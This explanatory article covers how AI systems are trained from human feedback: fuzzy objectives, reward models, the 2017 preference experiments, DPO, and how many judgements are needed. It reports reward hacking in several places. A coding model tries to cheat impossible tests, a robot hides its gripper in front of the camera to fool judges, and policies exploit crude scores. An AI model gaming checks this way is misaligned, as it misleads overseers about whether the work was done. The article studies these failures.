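# Learning from Human Feedback: Objectives That Cannot Be Scored Automatically, and the Cost in Human Time

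## Tasks whose success cannot be scored automatically

Learning from human feedback is a family of methods for training machines to meet goals that people can recognise but nobody knows how to write as a program. People judge what the machine produces, and a developer adjusts it to produce more of what they approved. Developers train chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude partly in this way, and researchers have also applied the methods to video games and simulated robots. The methods grew out of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error.

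### Learning from a score

In Breakout, an old Atari game, the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. The system being trained is a *policy*, a rule that takes the last few screen frames and assigns a probability to each joystick move. One full game is an *attempt* (the technical literature says "episode"), and the *reward* is the points earned by knocking out bricks. At first the policy moves the paddle more or less at random. After each batch of games, the training algorithm makes moves that came before high scores slightly more probable and moves that came before low scores slightly less probable.

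Let π(a | s) be the probability that the policy chooses action a in situation s, and let R = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T be the total points collected over the T steps of an attempt. Training adjusts the policy's parameters to make the average of R as large as possible. After each attempt, the simplest algorithms move the parameters in the direction that raises log π(a | s) for the actions taken, by an amount proportional to R − b, where b is the policy's usual score. An attempt that scores better than usual therefore reinforces every action in it, including the mistakes.

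Training takes many attempts because the score is one number for a whole game's worth of moves, and good moves stand out from lucky ones only over a great many games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), the paper that scaled up learning from people's comparisons to modern neural networks, puts the experience needed to play Atari games well at thousands of hours. This is manageable when the game keeps score, because a computer can run many copies at once and scoring takes no human time. The same is true of Go, where the rules settle who won, as CeSIA's *Oversight*, a textbook chapter on supervising AI, points out. If a person had to do the scoring, a thousand hours of play would take twenty-five forty-hour weeks to watch, for one policy and one game.

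### What makes an objective fuzzy

An objective is *fuzzy* if people can recognise when a policy meets it but no available program can score it reliably. If people cannot tell success from failure either, asking them does not help. An objective can stop being fuzzy as programs improve. For decades no program could identify what was in a photograph, and now trained ones can, although still nobody can write out the criteria for "contains a bus". To be reliable, a program's scores must match people's judgments of whatever strange attempts the policy produces in training, not just of a handful of examples.

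*Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide to writing test tasks for AI systems, offers a rough test of whether a goal is well specified. Two experts each write a checking program from the task description, and any solution that passes one program should also pass the other. Putting a list in alphabetical order meets this standard easily. The guide's example of a task to reject is "make this game more fun". One expert might measure how many minutes people play and the other how many players return the next day, and many games would pass only one of these checks.

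Other goals are hard to check for different reasons. Finding out whether a drug works mostly takes time. Once investigators have settled on an outcome, such as survival after five years, a program can count the survivors, but training has to wait five years for the result. A crash test gives a clear result almost immediately but destroys a car. Calling all of these tasks "hard to verify" hides such differences, and *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* compares the split between easy and hard to sorting birds into ravens and non-ravens. One reader commenting there expects machines to take over the tasks that are merely expensive to verify much sooner than the rest, which seems right because developers can pay for more tests.

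Disagreement between people is a separate problem. Ten people can each decide quickly whether a remark is offensive and still split five to five. Asking a thousand more would measure the split but not remove it. The objective isn't definite until somebody decides whose judgment counts, and even then it may be fuzzy.

Code that must pass a set of tests falls outside the definition, because a program runs the tests. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) attributes the fast progress of AI in coding, mathematics and web search largely to the ability of a system to check its output and try again until the check succeeds. Scrambling an egg is nearly a pure case of a fuzzy objective. Any cook can see whether the eggs are right, but a robot's reward would have to be a function of its sensor readings, and the 2017 paper, which uses this example, says it is not clear how to construct one. Telling a good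 joke is both fuzzy and contested. A microphone could measure the laughter, but that would be an unreliable score because people also laugh to be polite.

An exam can score only part of a tutoring lesson's success. It can measure whether the pupil can add fractions next month, but that result comes slowly. An observer can tell immediately whether the explanation was clear and the tutor patient, which no exam records, though a lesson can be delightful and teach nothing. A sales call is easier to score than it seems, because any order is recorded within minutes. The order doesn't show whether the seller was honest or whether the customer will be glad of the purchase in a year. Whoever does the scoring, the lesson and the call also take up the pupil's and the customer's time, which is separate from the time spent judging.

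Most jobs mix these kinds of task. A programmer's code has to pass its tests (checkable), read clearly to colleagues (fuzzy) and keep working through three years of changes (slow). Even work that looks fully checkable involves judgement. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, give the example of automated red teaming, in which one AI system looks for bad behaviour in another. Someone or something must choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the test situation and how to interpret the result. Standard tests of AI ability tend to leave out this kind of judgement. *benchmarking real work* criticises HCAST, a set of software tasks, for this omission and warns that HCAST scores may overstate what AI systems can do on long pieces of real work.

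### Why not write a rough score, or copy an expert?

When an objective can't be scored directly, a designer can score something close to it, but training may then raise the score without meeting the objective. Suppose the egg robot is rewarded for the yellowness and firmness of what is in the pan. On the first hundred attempts this may track quality well enough, since burnt eggs are brown and raw ones run. But training searches for whatever raises the score, and a rubbery yellow slab raises it as much as a good scramble does. If the designer adds a reward for stirring, the policy learns to make the same slab and stir it. Each fix closes one gap between the score and the goal, and further training then exploits another. This is a version of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

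Automatic checks can fail to match a task even when its goal is a simple physical outcome. *Learning the Task or Learning the Verifier* (2026) compares the instructions in several robot benchmarks with the checks that decide success. In one benchmark, the task of shaking a bottle counts as done once the robot has lifted the bottle. In another, the instruction is to put a bowl on top of the front bowl, but the check requires it to be on top of the back one. A manual review of a third benchmark, RoboDojo, found 20 tasks whose checks don't match their instructions, most often because the checks apply rules the instructions leave out or use rigid cut-offs.

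Models can cheat software tests too. Bowkis and colleagues cite a figure from the AI company Anthropic showing that its model Claude Opus 4.7, by default, tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time on coding tasks that were impossible to solve. Developers now plan for this. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the model's developers used automated attackers, some of them with access to the grading rules, to look for ways of earning credit on its training tasks without doing the work. The developers withdrew any task with a credible shortcut until they had repaired and rechecked it. A hand-written score can therefore work when the goal is already nearly checkable, though it needs continual repair. A score for jokes or kind words is harder to repair because there is much less to check it against.

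The other workaround is imitation. A developer records experts doing the task, then either trains the policy to copy them or infers what they were trying to achieve and uses that as the reward. This helps a good deal. For example, a language model trained on a large amount of human writing already produces passable summaries, so the people judging its attempts can choose between sensible candidates instead of reading through gibberish.

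But imitation has limits. Some behaviours are ones no one can demonstrate. The 2017 paper mentions robots with many joints and very un-human bodies, and one of its experiments taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which a viewer can recognise without being able to control the joints. A policy trained by imitation also makes small mistakes, which lead to situations the expert never encountered and so never showed how to recover from. And imitation doesn't train a policy to surpass the expert, because the recordings don't indicate which of two good performances was better.

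People can judge the results of tasks that cannot be scored automatically, and judging is often easier than doing the task. Many people who could never write a good joke can recognize one, for example. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic and previously at OpenAI, relies heavily on this principle in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024). He argues that people who evaluate a machine's research should be able to train it past the level that their own demonstrations would reach. CeSIA points to security as one exception, because an attacker needs only a single hole while the checker has to rule out all of them.

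### Does ease of checking decide what machines learn?

Jason Wei, who helped create OpenAI's o1 model, observes in his 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that many tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. A sudoku, for example, takes an hour to fill in and a minute to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as checking the sum. Other tasks are harder to verify than to solve. Someone can quickly propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years. Wei's "verifier's law" is that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify.

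Wei defines "verifiable" by five properties: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, checking one takes seconds, many checks can run at the same time, the verdict closely tracks real quality, and the check can rank solutions by how good they are rather than only pass or fail them. These properties matter, he argues, because a neural network learns most when it can take a great many small steps with a lot of information in each, which requires checks that are fast, accurate and easy to run in bulk. He adds that preparation can make a task more verifiable, as an answer key does for a mathematics competition or thorough tests do for a programming problem.

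The scrambled egg meets most of the criteria on this list. Most diners agree about it, they can judge it at a glance in a second or two, and they can say which of two plates is better. But many checks can't be run at once, because one person looks at one plate at a time. Wei's essay is somewhat unclear on this point. It counts a layperson clicking around a website as quick verification, but checking many websites simultaneously would require many laypeople.

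The evidence for the law is weaker than the word "law" suggests. "Proportional" is imprecise, since nobody has a unit for either quantity. Wei's main support is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers proposed, nearly all of them easy to verify. But he also says that benchmarks without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, and a record drawn from easily checked tasks cannot show how AI does on other tasks. Founder Collective's *Asymmetry of Verification* reports that in a later talk at Stanford, Wei contrasted AI's brilliance at competition mathematics with its trouble translating rare languages. The investment firm attributes the contrast to verification, but its example, Tlingit, also has very little text to learn from, which would explain the trouble just as well.

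How checkable a task seems also depends partly on which model attempts it. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes giving one research-reproduction task to 12 models spanning three years. The earliest models' attempts were so far off that a check would have had nothing to grade, and the task would have looked unverifiable at the time.

Ordinary writing is the most telling exception to Wei's claim. No program reliably scores an essay, yet language models write quite well. Bowkis and colleagues attribute this to training on human feedback or on the model's criticism of its own work. They call writing an "easy-to-supervise" fuzzy task, meaning one that people can judge dependably. Wei's claim still holds as a strong tendency if verification includes human judgement.

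Leike's account of fuzzy tasks concerns cases where that proviso starts to fail. Bowkis and colleagues use his spectrum, which runs from crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on the answer, to fuzzy ones, where the criteria are unclear and reasonable experts may differ. In the 2024 talk, Leike described the problem as a yes-or-no question whose true answer exists but is not available, such as which of two replies is less offensive, or whether anyone came to harm during a long series of actions by an AI agent. He said such questions were not too hard for now and a developer could pay people to answer them, but he expected that to end as the work of AI systems became too difficult for those people to judge.

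In January 2026, he wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that his team had not made much progress on *hard* fuzzy tasks, despite concentrating its research on supervising them for a good part of 2025. The team's best guess was that the fuzzy tasks for which it had labelled answers do not benefit from step-by-step reasoning, so its techniques had little to improve. He was still hopeful because he thought that much research has measurable results and that "taste", the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, takes up only a small part of a researcher's time. Bowkis and colleagues are more pessimistic, arguing that where human judgement is systematically wrong, training for approval leaves behind exactly the mistakes that reviewers miss.

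The definition above covers only tasks in which people can recognise success, so it excludes those hard cases. For the tasks it does cover, such as the egg, the joke and the patient explanation, people can supply the score that no program can. Their judgments are good but difficult to get in sufficient number, which raises the question of how much of their time this takes.

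## How comparisons by people become a training signal

Nobody can watch a policy practise for thousands of hours. The usual method asks people to judge a small sample of its attempts and trains a second program to predict their judgements. This program is the *reward model*, a neural network that takes in an attempt and puts out a score. Training then runs in a loop:

1. The policy makes a batch of attempts, which at first may be close to random.
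2. A person looks at two of them and picks the better one. This single judgement is a *comparison*.
3. A training algorithm adjusts the reward model until its scores fit the comparisons collected so far.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to earn higher scores from the reward model, just as it would with points from a game.
5. The policy now behaves differently, so people compare some of its new attempts and the reward model learns from those as well.

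The third step needs the most explaining, because the person has only said "the left one" and the reward model has to produce numbers.

### From choices to scores

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the formula that connects the two in 1952, as a way of ranking things from paired comparisons. If the reward model gives two attempts the scores r₁ and r₂, the Bradley-Terry model puts the chance that a person prefers the first at

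P(1 over 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))).

If two outputs have equal scores, a person has a 50 per cent chance of preferring either one. As the gap between the scores widens, the chance that the person prefers the higher-scoring output approaches 100 per cent. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one will beat the other.

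Suppose the scores are 2 and 1. The gap is 1, the formula gives 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73, and so the reward model predicts a 73 per cent chance that the person will choose the first attempt. Once the person has chosen, the *cross-entropy loss* measures how far off the prediction was:

loss = −[μ log P(1 over 2) + (1 − μ) log P(2 over 1)].

Here μ is 1 if the person chose the first attempt, 0 if they chose the second and ½ if they called it a tie. The loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31 if the person chose the first attempt and −log 0.27 = 1.31 if they chose the second. Training changes the reward model's parameters to reduce the average loss over all the comparisons. A choice that contradicts the model's prediction has more influence than one that agrees with it. In this example, the push on the two scores is proportional to 0.73 if the person contradicts the prediction and to 0.27 if they agree with it.

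The predicted preference depends only on the gap between the two scores. Scores of 102 and 101, like scores of 2 and 1, give a 73 per cent chance that a person will prefer the higher-scoring attempt. Because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change these predictions, developers usually shift the scores to an average of zero before they train a policy on them. For the same reason, comparisons don't show whether either attempt is any good.

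People sometimes press the wrong button, even when one attempt is obviously better, but the formula's predicted chance of this shrinks towards zero as the gap grows. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* therefore assumes that a person answers at random 10 per cent of the time. In the example above, this barely changes the prediction, from 0.73 to 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.71. The correction matters more when the gap is large. Without it, one mistaken answer on a pair with a gap of 10 points produces a loss of 10, as much as about 32 agreements in the example. With it, no single answer can produce a loss above 3.

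### The 2017 experiment

Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and their four co-authors, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, wanted to find out how close a policy could get to the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning without ever seeing the score. They gave contractors one or two sentences about each task and showed them pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, to compare. The contractors took an average of three to five seconds to answer.

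The reward model scored each moment and added the scores to get a clip's total, so it could gradually learn from people's choices between clips which moments they liked. Short clips gave it more detailed information than whole attempts, but single frames worked much worse. Raters needed a while to understand even a very short clip, so the researchers chose the shortest length at which judging time grew in step with clip length.

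The researchers also kept the task itself from revealing the goal. They blacked out the score display in the Atari games and let robot attempts continue after a fall, since ending early would hint that falling is bad. As baselines, they trained some policies on the true score and others on comparisons from an artificial judge that always preferred the clip with more points. The policies trained with the artificial judge show how well the method works without human mistakes.

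On eight simulated robot tasks, policies trained with 700 human comparisons performed nearly as well as policies trained on the true score. Depending on the task, human comparisons ranged from half as useful as artificial ones to equally useful. The exception was a task with a four-legged robot called Ant, where human comparisons worked better, apparently because people were instructed to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright. With 1,400 artificial comparisons, the policies did slightly better than those trained on the true score. The researchers guess that the reward model had learned to reward the behaviour that usually leads up to a success, which makes the task easier to learn.

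The seven Atari games were harder, and the researchers collected 5,500 human comparisons for them. In BeamRider and Pong, policies trained on 3,300 artificial comparisons matched or came close to those trained on the true score. In Space Invaders and Breakout, no number of artificial comparisons they tried was enough, though the policies did improve. Human comparisons usually did as well as the same number of artificial ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40 per cent fewer artificial ones. In Q\*bert, where a clip of a second or two can be confusing, the policy trained on human comparisons never got past the first level. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback*, however, lists both Q\*bert and Breakout as games where the system did not work at all.

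In the racing game Enduro, a policy trained on human comparisons did better than one trained on the game's true score. The game gives points for overtaking, and a policy that drives at random hardly ever overtakes, so the score gives it little to learn from. The human judges tended to prefer clips in which the car gained on the others, so the policy could learn from their comparisons long before it passed another car.

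The people judged less than 1 per cent of what the policies did, and the human work on each task took between 30 minutes and five hours in total. The researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the American minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing. They concluded that there was little point in reducing human time much further, which was true for clips that a non-expert can judge in four seconds.

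The best-known result is the backflip, a behaviour for which the simulator had no score. Teaching it took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time, while the policy accumulated some 70 hours of simulated practice. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand, which produced a much less elegant flip. They used 800 comparisons to teach a robot to run on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach a car in Enduro to keep level with other cars. This evidence is weaker than the rest because the researchers made the comparisons themselves, knowing how the method worked, and showed its success with a set of videos.

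Two of the failures come from the method itself. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the beginning, a Pong policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to win any, and volleyed the ball back and forth indefinitely. In the other failure, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object put its gripper between the object and the camera, and the judges mistakenly thought it was holding the object. The error was in their judgements, which the reward model had predicted correctly. OpenAI fixed this by drawing thick lines in the scene to help people judge depth.

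### What the reward model changed

Before 2017, researchers had already trained policies by fitting a model to human judgements. W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced a framework called TAMER in 2009, and they describe it in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2014). A trainer watches the policy act and rewards or punishes it, for instance by pressing keys. Because people react with a delay, TAMER spreads each signal over the last few actions. It then fits a model that predicts the trainer's reward for any action in any situation, and picks the action with the highest predicted reward. Trainers used it to teach tasks such as Tetris and balancing a pole.

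TAMER uses only the immediate reward, and Knox and Stone explain why this helped. People give more praise than punishment, so in a task that ends when the policy reaches a goal, a policy that plans ahead may collect more praise by going in circles than by reaching the goal. Knox and Stone reduced this problem, and in some cases solved it, by letting the task continue after the goal, but adding up raw approval over time is still risky.

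Comparisons avoid that problem, because someone who likes everything still has to choose. In *Interactive Robot Education*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag describe a loop much like the one above. The robot demonstrates a new behaviour, an expert says whether it is better or worse than the best one so far, and the robot updates its estimate of what the expert wants. They aimed to need only a few dozen judgements, so the algorithm reduces each behaviour to a list of numbers, such as how often the robot visited each place, and assumes that how much the expert likes a behaviour is a weighted sum of those numbers. That works on small tasks, but nobody knows which numbers would describe a more complex behaviour such as a backflip.

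The 2017 method replaced the weighted sum with a neural network that worked from the robot's raw state or the pixels on the screen, and it replaced whole demonstrations with clips. Compared with earlier experiments by the same French group, it used about a hundred times as many comparisons but less than ten times as much human time. The larger gain was over methods in which the policy learned only while a person watched and responded, so that each hour of practice required an hour of somebody's attention. A reward model lets the policy practice without a person watching, which is how less than an hour of judging could support 70 hours of attempts at a backflip.

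### Language models and the drift penalty

For a chatbot, an attempt is usually one answer to one prompt. Developers start with a language model trained first on a huge body of text and then on examples of good answers (*supervised fine-tuning*). The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. The reward model is often a copy of the language model with a final layer that outputs a single number instead of a prediction of the next word.

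This approach needs one addition. The reward model has only seen comparisons between fairly ordinary answers, so its scores mean little for text that looks nothing like them, and reinforcement learning will find such text if it scores well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The policy's reward for an answer y to a prompt x becomes

r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)],

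where π is the policy, π₀ is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reward model gives an answer 3 points, and the policy has become 1,000 times as likely to write that answer as the starting model was. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × log 1,000 = 0.69, leaving 2.31 points. Averaged over the policy's answers, the logarithm is a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions, the Kullback-Leibler or KL divergence, so technical papers speak of a "KL penalty".

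*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) includes samples from a model trained without the penalty, using an automatic scorer of sentiment as the reward. Asked to continue a story about a grateful woman, the model wrote "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!", and the scorer rated such text highly. The penalty also keeps the policy from giving the same high-scoring answer every time, but it doesn't prevent every side effect. According to *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, training on preferences lowered a model's scores on some public language tests. Mixing in some of the original text training reduced these losses without making raters like the answers less.

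### Skipping the reward model

Reinforcement learning on a large language model is expensive and often unstable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, worked out how to leave it out. Their method, DPO for short, starts from a known mathematical result about training with the drift penalty. The ideal policy takes the starting model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by exp(r / β), and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one:

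π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the rescaling factor. It is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, so no computer can calculate it exactly. But the equation also runs backwards, and gives the score that an answer must have had for the policy to be ideal:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the gap between two scores. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so they share the same Z(x), and it cancels. What remains is a prediction of the person's choice that depends on nothing except the policy and the starting model. The developer can put this prediction into the cross-entropy loss and train the policy on the comparisons directly:

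loss = −log σ(β log [π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)] − β log [π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻)]),

where y⁺ is the answer that the person chose, y⁻ is the one they rejected, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). (The prompt x is left out to keep the line short.)

When training begins, the policy is identical to the starting model, so the prediction for every pair is 50 per cent and the loss is 0.69. To raise the prediction to 73 per cent with β at 0.1, training has to shift the odds between the two answers by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. This requires only a small change per word, because an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words. If each answer is 200 words long, it is enough to make every word of the chosen answer about 2.5 per cent more likely and every word of the rejected one about 2.5 per cent less likely. The loss also gives the most weight to pairs that the policy still has in the wrong order.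 When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

In their tests on controlling sentiment, summarising and dialogue, DPO did at least as well as the usual reinforcement learning. The tests used models of up to 6 billion parameters, which was small even then, but developers have since used DPO widely. DPO saves computing, but people still have to make the comparisons, and it relies on the same assumptions about how they choose. In its basic form, it also leaves out the last step of the loop, because it learns from a fixed set of pairs and generates no new answers during training. A developer who wants people to judge the improved policy has to run another round.

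### What is standard in 2026

Open models are now commonly trained in three stages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of fully open language models, describes them as supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. *WildTrace* (2026) uses the same sequence to reproduce realistic training, with DPO as the second stage and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) as the third. In GRPO, the policy writes several answers to each prompt (eight in *WildTrace*), and the algorithm reinforces those that score above the group's average. This average serves the same purpose as b, the policy's usual score, in the simple algorithm for Breakout. The older standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trained a separate network to estimate the usual score.

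The source of the reward has also changed. *Relax* (2026), which describes a system for running this kind of training, traces a shift from learned reward models towards programs that run unit tests or check mathematical answers. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that DPO doesn't suit those rewards, because it needs pairs and has no natural place for a measured score. Programs therefore tend to score what they can check, while preferences cover much of the rest. The two overlap, since the 150,000 preference pairs in the Olmo recipe, which *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) lists by category, include thousands on mathematics.

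Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that "RLHF" has become a loose label for several overlapping methods. Strictly, the term means training with a reward model and reinforcement learning, while DPO belongs to a wider class of preference tuning. Readers can't tell from the label or the algorithm how much human judgement went into a model, since an AI judge can also pick the better of two answers.

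### Are comparisons the best thing to ask for?

Raters could instead give a mark out of five. The usual argument against marks is that people use them inconsistently. One rater may give a 3 where another would give a 4, and the same rater's standards may drift over an afternoon. The 2017 team gave this as their main reason for using comparisons, particularly for robots. They also used the artificial judge to test whether a reward model learns better from comparisons or scores. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better than exact scores, probably because the size of the scores varied so much. On Atari, neither was consistently better. Since the artificial judge never makes a mistake, the test doesn't show which question people answer more reliably.

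Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, tested that question with people, using 400 pairs of German-to-English machine translations of TED talks. Sixteen university students rated the 800 translations one at a time on a five-point scale, and 14 others chose between the two translations in each pair. Some items appeared twice to check whether each person's judgments were consistent. The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

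| | Five-point ratings | Pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters, raw | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Agreement after dropping inconsistent raters | 0.51 (8 of 16 kept) | 0.39 (5 of 14 kept) |
| Raters' agreement with themselves, raw | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Translation quality after training (BLEU; 27.0 before) | 28.1 | 27.8 |

Before any adjustment, people who rated translations agreed with one another about as poorly as people who chose between two translations. Ratings became more reliable than choices only after the researchers adjusted each person's marks for how generous that person was, which is impossible with choices, and then dropped the people who contradicted themselves. The people who compared pairs were more consistent with themselves, though the difference could easily have been chance, and they found the task slightly easier. They had trouble with pairs of similar quality,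 where a "no preference" button cannot record whether both translations are good or both are bad.

The last row of the table matters more for training. A reward model fitted to the ratings improved the translation system by 1.1 points on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with a human translation, and one fitted to the choices improved it by 0.8. Training directly on the logged ratings, without a reward model, improved it by only 0.5. Training on correct human translations of the same kind of talk would have improved it by up to 7 points.

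Several people rated each of the 800 translations, and the researchers averaged their marks, so improving the translation system took more than 800 judgements. To keep the reward model from overfitting, they also trained it on 90,000 translations that a program had scored. The result is still impressive next to an earlier attempt on an online shopping site, where 148,000 star ratings from users failed to improve the translation of product titles. The researchers blamed that failure on unreliable ratings.

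Stefan Riezler later complained, in Heidelberg University's *The Real Challenge of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, that people assert the superiority of comparisons without evidence. He is right about the evidence, but one study of 30 students and one language pair doesn't show that marks are better. Marks seem better when a few trained raters will judge many attempts, so that a developer can correct for their habits, and when it matters whether an attempt is good enough, not just better than another. Comparisons suit a changing crowd of strangers, and tasks such as the backflip, for which nobody has a scale in mind. Sometimes comparison isn't possible. For example, a customer who has just had one conversation with a sales agent can rate it but has no second conversation to compare it with.

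### What the method assumes about people

The Bradley-Terry formula is a case of the *noisy-rational*, or Boltzmann, model of human choice. This model assumes that a person assigns a fixed value to each attempt and picks an attempt with probability proportional to exp(k × value), where k measures how reliably the person follows their own values. If two attempts differ in value by 1, the person picks the higher-valued one 73 per cent of the time when k is 1, 95 per cent when k is 3, and 50 per cent when k is 0. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) examines how to set k, which affects how strongly a single answer should influence a reward model. Most reward models for language use the same k for everyone.

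The model is defensible. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites a justification from the principle of maximum entropy, which roughly means that the formula assumes as little as possible beyond what is known about the person. The formula is also easy to compute, and random errors average out over enough comparisons. The robot experiments came close to the true score with real people, who surely did not follow the formula exactly.

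The reward model also fails when preferences don't form a single ranking. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer a blunt answer, 40 per cent prefer a gentle one, and all of them are quite certain. The reward model learns a gap of 0.4 points between the answers, the same gap it would learn if everyone only slightly preferred the blunt one. Apart from the drift penalty, nothing then stops the policy from becoming blunt with everyone. A single person may also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because a different feature stands out in each pair. No set of scores can reproduce those choices, and the best fit gives all three attempts the same score.

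Systematic mistakes, as with the hidden gripper, are worse because more data only reinforces them in the reward model. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) argues that if the noisy-rational model cannot explain people's behaviour when their goal is known, nobody can use it to infer the right goal from their behaviour. That is too strong for comparisons in practice, where a reward model can be useful even if it gets some of the ranking wrong. But it does explain why allowing for a 10 per cent chance of random answers only partly fixes the problem. That correction covers accidental errors, but not a judge's consistent preference for the more confident of two answers.

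Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, make the broadest objection. They argue that feedback depends on the person giving it, the setting, and the stage of the process. A doctor may judge a medical answer more cautiously than someone trying out an app on their phone, and an expert can judge situations that a novice cannot. Their paper is a call for research, with 18 open questions and no experiment, so it doesn't show how much damage the simple model does. They also concede that more realistic models would probably make learning harder.

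People's standards can change during training because the training loop changes what they see. Judges also tire and learn. Someone who has watched several hundred backflip attempts may start to insist on a clean landing, which they would not have thought to ask for in the first ten minutes. The reward model is trained on early and late choices together, as if people had applied the same standard throughout.

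## How many judgements are needed, and why they must be renewed

Choosing between two clips answers one yes-or-no question, which provides at most one *bit* of information. Conveying a complicated preference this way therefore takes a great many comparisons. The number grows with the mistakes people make, the complexity of the goal, and the range of situations the policy must handle.

### What one comparison is worth

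An answer delivers its whole bit only if both outcomes were equally likely beforehand and the person never errs. If people pick the wrong attempt at random in a fraction e of cases, information theory puts the most that one answer can convey at

1 − H(e) bits, where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

With 10 per cent errors, each comparison gives 0.53 bits, so errors waste nearly half of the judging time. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) observed error rates of 5 to 10 per cent among their contractors and assumed 750 comparisons an hour. That makes about 400 to 535 bits an hour, which fits their estimate of a few hundred. Claude Shannon estimated that English text carries roughly one bit per letter, so an hour of judging provides about as much information as a short paragraph.

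Text is harder to judge than video games. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), two contractors who compared the same pair of summaries of Reddit posts agreed 72 per cent of the time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports 73 per cent agreement among the raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. If every pair has a right answer and raters err independently, 72 per cent agreement means that each rater is right about 83 per cent of the time, and each answer provides about a third of a bit of information. This estimate is rough, since some of the disagreement surely comes from taste rather than error.

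Asking several people about the same pair makes the answer more reliable. In the summary project, taking the majority of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 per cent. It also tripled the rater time needed for each pair, so Stiennon and colleagues usually collected answers on new pairs instead. When they discarded answers that raters had given with little confidence, the reward model became less accurate, presumably because even a doubtful answer carries some information.

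Ouyang and colleagues saved time by asking raters to rank between four and nine answers at once. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons but at most 18.5 bits of information, because nine answers can be ordered in only 362,880 ways. The comparisons overlap because a ranking that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C. When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. They fixed this by training on all the comparisons from each prompt together.

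Comparisons also give little information about how much better one clip is than another. Ibarz and colleagues point out that a judge gives the same answer whether two clips are worth 10 and 11 points or 10 and 100. A reward model can learn the difference in size only if other pairs happen to link the two cases. In games where points are rare, nothing happens in either clip of most pairs, and the judge can only call them equal. On Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two games of this kind, policies that learned from comparisons alone made no progress. They improved once the researchers added recordings of an expert player, and across the nine games such recordings typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play.

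### How the number grows with the goal

Suppose, as Akrour and colleagues did for their robots, that people's liking for an answer is a weighted sum of d features, such as its length, its politeness and whether it answers the question. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to n comparisons is then a logistic regression, a standard statistical problem. When the two attempts in each pair are close in quality, the typical error ε in a predicted gap between scores is about 2√(d/n), which means that a developer needs

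n ≈ 4d/ε²

comparisons. With 100 features and an error of 0.1, enough to move a predicted preference from 50 to 52.5 per cent, n is 40,000. Twice as many features need twice as many comparisons, but halving the error takes four times as many. Lopsided pairs push the number up further because their outcome is no surprise.

The formula leaves out the work of finding the features. A reward model that starts out as a language model already has many of them, which helps to explain why it need not start from scratch on a new kind of text. The largest reward model that Stiennon and colleagues tested on news articles had been trained only on judgements of Reddit summaries. It agreed with people's choices between news summaries 66.5 per cent of the time, almost as often as people agreed with one another (66.9 per cent).

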